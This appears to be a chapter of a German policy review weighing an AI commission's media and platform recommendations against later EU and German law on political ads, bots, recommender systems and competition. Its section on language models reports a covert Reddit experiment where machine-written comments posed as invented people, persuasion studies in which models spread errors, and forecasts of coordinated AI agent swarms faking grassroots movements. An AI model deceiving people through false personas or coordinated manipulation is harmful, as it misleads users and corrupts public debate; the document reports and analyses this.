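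Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, goes further than the group on the second and third demands. Every political advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and states whether targeting was involved. A linked notice must give further details, such as the amount spent. For targeted online advertising, people must also get an explanation of the main criteria and of any use of AI. The group had asked for an option to learn more, whereas the Regulation requires part of that information to be shown to every viewer.

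The Regulation allows online targeting with personal data only if the advertiser or platform collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. It forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health, even with consent. It also forbids targeting anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. A party may still advertise to everyone who reads a certain website, since this requires no personal data.

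The Regulation does less for research. It provides for a European repository of online political advertisements, which will let researchers see who paid for what, but not whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. Other work has begun to answer that question. In a 2024 study in *PNAS*, Hackenburg and Margetts had the language model GPT-4 write political messages tailored to individual participants and compared them with general messages by the same model. Both kinds persuaded people, but the tailored ones did no better overall. This suggests that microtargeting is less powerful than the group feared, though the objection to contradictory promises remains.

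Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the new rules applied, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both complained that the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. TikTok had banned political advertising years before. These withdrawals ended much of the microtargeting that worried the group, along with much of the advertising that the labels and the repository would have made visible. Parties can still publish ordinary posts on these platforms, where recommender systems determine who sees them.

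The Regulation applies directly in Germany, but when the rules took effect, the country lacked the law it needed to designate who would enforce them. The federal government's draft, the Politische-Werbung-Transparenz-Gesetz, gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which also oversees online platforms.

### Did social bots exist?

The group asked scientists, security agencies and civil society groups whether social bots could influence political opinion, and received very different answers, according to the Bundestag's September summary. In an earlier discussion paper, the technology assessment office, TAB, had treated the existence of social bots as a fact. It described simple bots that react to a keyword such as "refugees" by posting a picture or sharing a comment, and more complex ones that can hold a conversation. Simple bots were the most common, and anyone with a little programming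 knowledge could build one from online instructions.

The most sceptical view came from Gallwitz (2020), a computer scientist in Nuremberg, who told the commission in *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* that he had not found a single social bot on Twitter in more than a year of searching. He called the belief in them a conspiracy theory. Researchers often counted any account with more than 50 tweets a day as a bot, though some members of the Bundestag tweeted more than that themselves. Others relied on Botometer, a detection program. When Gallwitz and the journalist Michael Kreil tried to replicate a study of the German parties' Twitter followers, Botometer flagged 270,000 of 520,000 accounts. They checked 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots.

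This is strong evidence that the detector was unreliable, but it doesn't prove that there were no bots. If 2.5 per cent of the 270,000 flagged accounts, or 6,750, had been automated, a random sample of 109 would still have contained no bots about one time in sixteen. When checking accounts by hand, Gallwitz also took irony, sensible replies and comments on the day's news as signs of a human author, a weakness that mattered little in 2020.

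The group shared Gallwitz's low opinion of the technology, but did not go as far as he did. It wrote in September that, from a technical point of view, a bot that constantly posts generated content was "highly unlikely" to influence a political discussion, because political debate depends too much on context and its vocabulary changes too fast. Gallwitz's statement gave the example of the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku, which had taken its programmer 13 years and 350,000 lines of code and could still be recognised as a bot at the first searching question. He wrote that adapting a bot to a new political topic would take weeks, by which time the debate would be over.

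### What language models changed

Both of the group's technical reasons are now obsolete. A language model can follow an argument through a long thread, and a few sentences of instructions are enough to prepare it for a new topic. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested this kind of persuasion on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments, some posing as invented people such as a trauma counsellor, and users said more than 100 times that the accounts had changed their view. When the forum's members learned of the experiment afterwards, they protested, and the researchers decided not to publish the results, so nobody can properly assess how the accounts compared with humans.

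The evidence on persuasion itself is stronger. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and the conversations shifted opinions. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the versions trained or instructed to do this also got more facts wrong. The participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas people on a social network can scroll past.

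Because of that difference, one of Gallwitz's arguments remains relevant. He argued that reach on Twitter depends on followers or unusually good posts, and that an account that keeps posting dull messages loses its audience. Language models make messages easier to produce but don't supply an audience, and OpenAI's reports on covert campaigns that used its models describe many that reached few real people. Accounts can partly compensate by commenting on one another's posts until a recommender system promotes them. In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned of "swarms" of AI agents that would coordinate in this way, adapt to reactions and imitate a grassroots movement. Their warning is a forecast, but a plausible one. The group's judgement of "highly unlikely" no longer holds for effects on a single discussion, but an effect on an election remains unproven.

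### Detection and the duty to label

The group thought fully automatic detection too unreliable and preferred a hybrid method described in a report for the Federal Office for Information Security (p. 481). Software picks out suspicious accounts, and people then examine them. This was sensible after the experience with Botometer, but it depends on people being able to recognise a bot. Yang and Menczer showed in 2023 that this ability had become unreliable. They found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT, and found it only because some accounts had carelessly posted the model's standard refusals. Patterns across many accounts, such as shared timing or mutual promotion, are now a better clue than the text of any one account. The platforms can see these patterns more easily than outsiders can.

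The same doubts explain why the group recommended mandatory labels only with reservations. Gallwitz compared the idea to a labelling duty for pickpockets. Nobody could reliably identify social bots, so a duty to label them could not be reliably enforced. The group also feared that labels would create a false sense of security (p. 481), since readers might take every unlabelled account for a person.

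The states had already decided otherwise in Section 18(3) of the draft State Media Treaty, which the group describes on p. 484. It required a clearly legible notice on automated content in social networks if the account looks as though a person runs it, and it came into force with the treaty. The rule is useful even if it misses some bots, because it gives a regulator grounds to act once an operator has been exposed by other means. However, language models have widened a gap in it. The notice must state that a program controlling the account created and sent the content automatically. The Zurich researchers read each machine-written comment before posting it, and an operator who does the same, or merely presses "send", could argue that the rule does not apply.

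## Rules for platforms and the dissenting opinions

The duty to label bots is a small part of the State Media Treaty, which also regulates how search engines and social networks treat other people's journalism. The project group called the draft treaty's transparency duties only a first step (p. 474 in Schröder and Röspel's reading version), and in its own proposals on platforms it mostly asked for more transparency.

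### Ranking criteria under the State Media Treaty

The group wanted consumers to be able to see the criteria a service uses to filter or rank search results and products (p. 488). The treaty already contained such a rule for journalism. It applies to intermediaries that gather, select and present other people's journalistic content without combining it into a product of their own, and that have at least a million users a month in Germany.

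Under § 93, these intermediaries must explain in plain language what decides whether content gets onto the service and stays there. They must also give the main criteria for selecting and presenting content, state the weight of each, and explain how the algorithms work. A platform using score A from the earlier example would have to state that it ranks items by likely clicks and comments and that comments count for more, but it would not have to publish the formula.

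§ 94 forbids intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic content if they have a particularly strong influence on whether people find it. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically obstruct certain providers. Intermediaries are therefore judged largely by criteria they set themselves. A network can rank news of a council's school closures below a talk show insult every day and still comply, provided it treats all publishers alike. Normally only the affected provider can complain, and the regulator may act on its own initiative only in obvious cases.

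Some of the section numbers the chapter cites do not match the treaty that came into force. On p. 484 the group applied the non-discrimination duties in "§§ 94 f." to media platforms and user interfaces, such as a cable operator's channel package or the home screen of a smart TV. In the final text, § 94 sets these duties for intermediaries, such as search engines, and § 95 covers the documents intermediaries must give regulators. The corresponding rules for media platforms and user interfaces are in §§ 82 and 84. Anyone relying on p. 484 would therefore think that search engines only had to be transparent. The reference to § 18(3) for bot labels is correct.

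An early dispute under § 94 involved the federal government. In late 2020 Google began showing information from the Federal Health Ministry's portal in prominent boxes, which annoyed commercial health sites. The state media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened a case, but in February 2021 a Munich court stopped the arrangement first, under cartel law.

In recommendations on EU platform law, die medienanstalten (2026), the joint organisation of the state media authorities, proposed more favouritism of roughly this kind. It wants to make content from especially trustworthy providers more visible, including public authorities, public broadcasters, quality journalism and recognised research institutions. Such a duty is compatible with a ban on discrimination only if the law lists the exceptions, and the project group suggested none for its own findability demand.

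### What Britain and France proposed

Most of the big intermediaries serve Germany from Ireland, and EU law generally leaves regulating an online service to the country where the company is based. The group reported that France wanted to change this for social networks by giving jurisdiction to every member state where problems arose (p. 483). A French government white paper also called for independent checks on the algorithms that determine what users see.

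The EU did not adopt the French idea of jurisdiction. In November 2023, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok had brought over an Austrian law on unlawful content, its Court of Justice held that a member state may not impose general obligations on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the EU. The case did not concern the German treaty, but the ruling casts doubt on whether the treaty's rules for intermediaries can apply to companies based in Dublin.

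The group thought the debate was most advanced in Britain, where it had started with revelations about disinformation around Brexit (pp. 482–483). In April 2019 two British ministries proposed a "duty of care" that would require companies to deal with harm arising on their services, including harm from legal content. An independent regulator with wide access to the companies' data would check whether they did enough. The harms listed included child abuse images, terrorist propaganda, cyberbullying and disinformation.

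Britain eventually passed a narrower law, the Online Safety Act 2023. The government had dropped planned duties on legal content that is harmful to adults after critics warned of censorship, and the Act does not cover most disinformation. The duties to protect children are broader. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Of the two models, the British one is closer to what the EU did next.

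### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. All online platforms except those of small companies must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them easily.

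Very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of its population), have further duties. They must offer at least one ranking that does not rely on profiling. At least once a year, they must also assess the systemic risks their service poses, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children.

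Before a federal election, for example, a video platform would have to examine whether its ranking promotes clips that coordinated accounts have pushed. If the platform finds a serious risk, it must reduce that risk, perhaps by giving less weight to sudden bursts of comments. An outside auditor then checks the platform's work, and the platform publishes the results. The European Commission can fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaches.

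The group had said that a core task of media policy was to create transparency through independent access to data and compulsory reports that outsiders can verify (p. 457). The Act comes close to this. Its weak point is that the company writes its own risk assessment and chooses and pays the auditor.

According to the Bundestag's September summary, the group recommended that intermediaries with a wide reach open data interfaces to journalists, researchers and market regulators. It left open who should see which data and what duties to store and document data should apply. In 2021 the Bundestag gave researchers a first, limited right to information from social networks by amending the Network Enforcement Act. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act then went much further.

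Researchers who want to study whether a platform's ranking isolates users can now apply for its internal data. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, explain how they will keep the data secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. The national authority in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for most big platforms, decides on the application. The platform can ask for changes if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Applications became possible only on 29 October 2025, after the Commission had settled the details. The data could eventually supply the proof about filter bubbles that the group had made a condition for regulation.

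The Act lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works, as the group wanted. It does not give journalists a right of their own. It does give researchers at non-profit organisations access to data that is already public on a platform, and a journalist who works for such an organisation may qualify.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers' access to public data, keeping a deficient archive of advertisements and misleading users with X's blue verification badges. A minority report published by Austria's parliament condemns the fine as the climax of decades of efforts to control the internet and suppress unwelcome opinions. None of the three breaches concerned a failure to delete lawful opinions, so the fine is poor evidence for that charge. The criticism is stronger against the rules on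 systemic risk, because "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague and the Commission decides whether a company has done enough about them.

The group also worried about voice assistants, which usually answer a query with a single result and so leave little room for variety (pp. 485–486). AI search engines now raise the same problem on a larger scale, and they also rewrite their sources. This makes it harder to say that they present other people's content without making a product of their own, as the State Media Treaty's definition requires. A legal opinion for die medienanstalten examines how far the Digital Services Act covers AI search engines and whether they keep the Act's protection from liability for other people's content.

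### Rating recommender systems by criticality

The group proposed rating recommender systems by "criticality", meaning how much damage they could do (p. 490). A system would score higher if it had many users and a wide reach, if it personalised heavily, or if its users included people with special legal protection, such as children or employees. The Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, had recommended a similar approach a year earlier. It wanted to sort algorithms into five levels by their potential for harm and ban those at the top completely or in part, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*.

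The Digital Services Act uses only the first of the group's criteria, the number of users, to decide which services are very large. A discussion forum with 48 million monthly users in the EU that shows all posts newest first would have to assess its systemic risks. A video app with 30 million, most of them under 18, that personalises every clip would not, although it would score higher on the group's other two criteria.

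Article 28 of the Act protects the app's young users. It requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy and safety for them, and it bans showing them advertising based on profiling. Only small companies are exempt. The group had wanted youth protection bodies to acquire the skills to check whether AI systems select unsuitable content for children (p. 471), and Article 28 cannot have any effect unless somebody has those skills.

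The EU threshold of 45 million users is crude, but a company can count its users and a court can check the figure. Agreeing on how personalised a feed is would be much harder. The threshold can also miss networks that matter in national politics. A network with 20 million users in Germany and few elsewhere would reach almost a quarter of the population without counting as very large, though it would far exceed the State Media Treaty's threshold of one million.

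The AI Act sorts systems by risk, so it could have brought the EU closer to the group's idea. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of very large social networks as high-risk, but the final Act leaves them out of that category.

### Competition, concentration and the digital tax

Work on changes to cartel law was already under way when the group called for them. The economics ministry had published a draft in January 2020, and the cabinet approved the bill two days after the date on the September summary. It is therefore hard to credit the commission with the result, § 19a of the Act against Restraints of Competition, which came into force in January 2021.

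Ordinary cartel law requires the Federal Cartel Office to prove, market by market, that a company is dominant and has abused its position. § 19a lets the office establish that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets", based on factors such as its finances, its access to data and how far other businesses depend on it. For the next five years, the office can prohibit the company from certain practices, such as favouring its own services, without proving dominance in each market. The office has designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

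Publishers have already benefited from the office's investigation of Google News Showcase, a service in which Google pays publishers to present their articles. The office closed the case in December 2022 after Google gave up plans to include Showcase content in its general search results and assured publishers that taking part would not affect their ranking.

Two further recommendations on p. 488 were less developed. The group wanted the EU to revise how it defines media markets and to consider them separately. The Commission's new 2024 guidance on market definition covers free digital services, where companies compete for attention and data. The European Media Freedom Act introduced separate treatment by requiring member states to assess how large media mergers would affect media pluralism and editorial independence, in addition to the usual competition review. The group also suggested examining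 a code of conduct for companies whose importance extends across markets, but did not say what it should contain.

Media concentration law has changed less. The group noted in September that the State Media Treaty had not adapted this law to the new markets. The treaty presumes that a company has too much power over opinion when its television channels reach 30 per cent of viewers over a year, or 25 per cent if it also dominates a related media market. A social network without a television channel has a share of zero, however many people get their news there. The weakness that the group identified was still there five years later, when Gounalakis (2025), chair of the commission that monitors media concentration, wrote in *Social Media, KI & Co* that dangers to diversity had long ceased to come only from broadcasting.

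The digital tax has made little progress either. The group justified it by arguing that AI-based services gave platforms a disproportionate share of advertising revenue (p. 456). Austria had introduced a 5 per cent tax on online advertising in 2020. In Germany, the CDU/CSU and SPD promised in their coalition agreement of April 2025 only to examine a levy on platforms that use media content, with the proceeds going to the media. Soon afterwards the federal commissioner for culture, Wolfram Weimer, suggested a rate of 10 per cent. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, objected that Germany should be discussing fewer trade barriers, and the US government threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies.

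The group called for a tax, which is legally easier to introduce than a special levy but less certain to preserve a variety of media. Tax revenue goes into the general budget, so it would help newspapers only if parliament decided to spend it on them. The government can reserve the proceeds of a special levy for the media, but the Federal Constitutional Court allows such levies only under strict conditions, including a close connection between those who pay and the purpose of the money.

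### Who supervises the platforms

The group had asked for stronger state media authorities and for better coordination with the federal government. The authorities have acquired some technical tools, including KIVI, a program that searches online content for likely violations. Coordination has become harder because each new EU law needs a German body to supervise compliance.

In 2024 the Bundestag made the Federal Network Agency the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act. In June 2026 it also made the agency the central supervisor for AI, with the CDU/CSU and SPD voting in favour and the AfD, Greens and Die Linke against. heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reported that critics warned of a muddle of federal and state powers. The state chancellery of Rhineland-Palatinate had insisted that the states are responsible for recommender systems, generative AI and content moderation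 where these affect the media and the formation of opinion.

A German publisher who suspects Google of making its articles hard to find could now turn to a state media authority under § 94, to the Federal Cartel Office under § 19a, or to the European Commission. The Commission may matter most for the biggest platforms. A statement to Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, called on it to use its decisive powers over them. These overlapping routes are an example of the duplicate structures the group had hoped to avoid.

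The states are trying to solve part of the problem with the Digital Media State Treaty, which amends the State Media Treaty. The Rundfunkkommission's *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen an europarechtliche Bestimmungen*, a comparison of texts for the consultation, proposed adapting the State Media Treaty to the EU's rules on media freedom, political advertising and AI, and creating a legal basis for the technical tools that media regulators use. A motion in the parliament of Lower Saxony supported the plan to have the state media authorities supervise compliance with the AI Act's labelling duties in journalism.

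The government of Schleswig-Holstein told its parliament on 3 July 2026 that the treaty was in preparation (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026). By 11 August, the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) contained a full text in the names of all 16 states. Every state parliament must consent to the treaty, so a single refusal could stop it.

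### The dissents and the critics

The printed paper gives Durz and Kemmer's reasons for dissenting on media markets, but the two shorter versions do not. Schröder and Röspel reprint no dissent or reply from this chapter, and neither version shows whether the two CDU/CSU members objected to the digital tax, the changes in cartel law or the analysis behind both.

The shorter versions also record no objections from the SPD, AfD, FDP, Greens or Die Linke, but these groups may have had some. Readers can find out who else dissented and who replied only from the printed paper.

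Die Linke explained why it abstained on the report as a whole. Petra Sitte, its member in the project group, said the report lacked proposals for basing AI on a different, European concept of social and democratic values. In a press release that Hoffmann quotes in the weekly *Jungle World*, she complained that the commission defined Europe's development merely as competition with the United States and China, and called this focus on Europe as an economic location wrong. She objected to the report's general direction and did not mention the media chapter. Her criticism applies less to that chapter, where the group put independent journalism and a plural public sphere first.

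According to Hoffmann, the SPD proposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV" to protect people from discrimination by software that assesses their creditworthiness or job applications, but the commission could not agree on it. The name refers to the associations that inspect German cars. The SPD's parliamentary group did not mention the idea when it listed its successes in October 2020, all of which concerned work and social security. The AI Act has since classed both kinds of software as high-risk, but their providers will mostly assess them without an outside inspector.

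Hoffmann also criticised the commission because none of its project groups had developed concrete measures, and noted that the media group had not explained what its digital tax should look like. The criticism about the tax is justified. The group named the services it wanted to tax, but apparently did not specify a rate, a turnover threshold or a use for the money. The group was similarly vague about cartel law, although the ministry's detailed draft had been public for months.

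The demand for data access was more concrete. The group specified which companies should open their interfaces and to which three kinds of recipient, and it recognised that the conditions of access still needed work. The EU took another five years to settle those conditions for researchers. The group's treatment of criticality was somewhere in between. It gave legislators usable criteria but did not decide who would do the rating or what a company with a high score would have to do.
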